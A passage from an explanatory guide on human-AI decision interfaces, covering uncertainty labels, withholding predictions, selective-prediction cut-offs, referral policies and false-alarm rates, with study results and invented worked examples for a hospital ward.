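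### Telling people which kind of uncertainty they face

A message can attribute uncertainty to random variation (aleatoric uncertainty) or to the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Researchers dispute whether models can reliably distinguish the two. Another question is whether users would respond differently to each explanation if models could.

In *More Than Confidence Scores*, Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026) tested this with 240 people who predicted health insurance costs with AI help. Both kinds of message made people rely on the AI less than with no uncertainty information, and the message about random variation reduced reliance more. Both also modestly improved people's satisfaction with the system and how useful they found it.

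However, people without extra knowledge should arguably have responded the other way round. Suppose the AI predicts a cost of $6,000, and actual costs vary randomly by about $2,000 in either direction. The user can't foresee random variation either, so $6,000 is still the best prediction. But if the AI has little data on this type of customer, a user who knows such customers well may be able to improve on the prediction, so the message about limited knowledge is the better reason to rely on one's own judgment.

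Someone with information the model lacks, such as a customer's plans for surgery, may be able to partly predict variation that the model can't. Relying less on the model is an improvement only if people's final predictions become more accurate.

Designers could reduce the confusion by adding an action to each label. For random variation, the screen could show "Costs like these vary widely, so plan for the whole range." For limited knowledge, it could show "Few similar customers in the data. Ask a colleague who handles these policies." Asrzad and colleagues' results show that the two labels have different effects, so designers have reason to test such wording before using it.

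### Withholding the recommendation

An interface can leave out the prediction instead of adding a warning. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) examines what people lose or gain without the prediction. The study's 599 participants each labeled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. Four of the photographs were ordinary, and the other 12 were unfamiliar to the model because the researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost.

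The model was a Wide Residual Network, an older type of image classifier, which correctly labeled 82.5% of ordinary photographs. One group saw no predictions. The others saw the model's top answer with its confidence score, its top ten answers with their confidence scores, or a conformal prediction set.

The researchers called an image hard if the model gave the right label a low probability. On easy unfamiliar images, people were right 89.6% of the time when shown the model's top answer, 85.7% when shown its top ten and 79.5% when shown a prediction set. All three displays contained the right label for every image in this group, so an interface that withheld predictions whenever an image was blurred would have hidden many correct answers.

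The results for hard unfamiliar images were very different:

| Size of prediction sets | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten answers | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (30 labels on average) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger (91 labels on average) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

In the first row, the model's top answer was always wrong, and people did better without it. They did better still with the prediction set, which contained the right label for 90% of these images. Without the set, they would have done more than 20 points worse.

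In the second row, the top ten answers contained the right label for only 20% of the images, and people who saw them did 22 points worse than people who saw nothing. The prediction sets again contained the right label 90% of the time, but this didn't help people, who had to find it among about 91 labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better for hard, unfamiliar images that need very large sets.

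That advice would be hard to follow exactly in an interface, because the researchers used the correct labels to decide which images were hard. A real tool would have only the size of the set to go by. In the larger-set group, the sets for easy unfamiliar images averaged 28 labels, almost as many as those for the hard images in the first row. A cut-off near 30 would therefore hide good predictions along with bad ones, though a much higher cut-off might work.

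Each row also covers only ten images. People working alone did much better on the images in the second row, although the model needed larger sets for them. Withholding may have looked good there because people could still recognise things the model could not.

The sets' coverage was not guaranteed on altered images. It stayed high because the sets grew larger, but the researchers saw coverage of roughly 80% across other samples of altered images. People still relied heavily on the sets. Of those who saw them, 48% chose all their answers for unfamiliar images from the set, compared with 25% of those who saw the top ten answers and 3% of those who saw one answer.

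The group without predictions never learned that a model had declined to answer, so the comparison measures only the effect of having no prediction. A message such as "No prediction: too few similar cases" might make people more careful, or less confident in a correct judgment.

### How many cases to leave to people

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off and otherwise abstains. A higher cut-off lowers the error rate among the answers but leaves more cases to people. (Papers on selective prediction often call the share of cases answered "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a range.)

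Suppose the ward's tool is used to predict whether each of 1,000 patients will have a long or short stay. Staff follow every prediction it makes. When it makes none, they decide for themselves and are wrong about 35% of those patients. All the numbers are invented, and both kinds of mistake count equally.

| Confidence needed for an answer | Patients answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Staff mistakes on the rest | All mistakes |
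|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 160 | 16.0% | 0 | 160 |
| 65% | 900 | 115 | 12.8% | 35 | 150 |
| 80% | 700 | 55 | 7.9% | 105 | 160 |
| 90% | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 175 | 200 |

The ward as a whole makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off of 65%, which leaves staff to judge only the 100 patients on whom the tool is wrong 45% of the time. A cut-off of 90% makes the tool look best, because only 5% of its answers are wrong, but the ward then makes the most mistakes and staff have to judge 500 patients without help.

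If staff were wrong about half of those 100 patients, the total would be 165, and the tool should give an answer for every patient. A developer choosing the cut-off therefore needs to know both the tool's error rate and how often staff are wrong about the patients it would leave to them.

Any of these cut-offs would let through the confident prediction for the mistyped frailty score of 10, so the interface needs a separate check on the inputs.

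### Referring a case with or without the prediction

An interface can refer a case to a person and still show the AI's prediction. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used a fact-checking experiment to compare policies for referring cases and showing predictions. The best policy used the AI's decision when its confidence was high and referred the other cases to people along with the AI's prediction. However, showing the prediction added almost nothing to accuracy.

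People in that experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A warning that encourages people to trust themselves could lead them to give the predictions even less weight.

An experiment with professional radiologists supports a stronger separation between human and AI decisions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A radiologist and a model examining the same image may be misled by the same feature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two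 independent opinions.

According to the paper, unless radiologists can avoid these mistakes, the best design would give each case to either a person or the AI alone, and rarely to a person with AI help. A recommendation interface can withhold its prediction and leave a case to the person, but it can't leave a case to the AI, because the person always makes the final decision.

Designers shouldn't withhold every uncertain prediction, because people labelling images gained a lot from prediction sets on some of the hard images. Withholding makes the most sense when the interface would otherwise show a single answer that is probably wrong and the person has good evidence of their own. If the person has little evidence, even a poor prediction may be better than none, as it was for the short biographies.

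### False alarms

Most warnings can be false when few cases are unfamiliar. Suppose 2% of a ward's patients are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 18 unfamiliar ones and 98 familiar ones, so about 84% of the 116 warnings are false.

The harm depends on how staff respond. Suppose the tool is right for 85% of familiar patients and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while staff are right for 75% of both. If staff ignore the tool whenever they see a warning, they will on average make 4.5 more correct decisions about the 18 unfamiliar patients but 9.8 fewer about the 98 familiar ones.

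The warnings therefore make decisions worse overall, even though staff are much better than the tool on unfamiliar patients. The next table shows how the overall effect changes if the detector flags fewer familiar patients but still catches 90% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Familiar patients flagged | Total warnings | False warnings | Change in correct decisions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
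| 10% | 116 | 84% | −5.3 |
| 5% | 67 | 73% | −0.4 |
| 2% | 38 | 52% | +2.5 |
| 1% | 28 | 35% | +3.5 |

Warnings can improve decisions even when about half of them are false, as long as a missed problem does more harm than a false alarm. In practice, a stricter detector usually also misses more unfamiliar patients, so the gains would be smaller than those in the table.

False warnings do less harm if staff respond by spending a minute checking the record for errors and then use the prediction as usual. In that case, 98 false warnings take up 98 minutes but don't turn any correct decisions into wrong ones. An unreliable detector is therefore better used to prompt a quick check than to withhold predictions, which would force staff to rely on their own judgment for all 116 patients.

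Staff may also stop reading warnings when more than five are false for every true one. The improvements in *Warnings and Endorsements* may not carry over to a ward with that many false alarms. The researchers tied each warning to the input values that made a case an outlier, so participants presumably saw no false alarms and had no reason to start ignoring warnings.

Endorsements are less vulnerable to this problem. Of the 884 patients without a warning, only 2 are unfamiliar, so "similar to past patients" would be wrong about 0.2% of the time. The endorsement alone helped people almost as much as the warning did. But the 0.2% figure assumes the detector catches 90% of every kind of unfamiliar patient, and the wine experiment gives reason to doubt that. An endorsement should therefore also name the inputs the tool compared.
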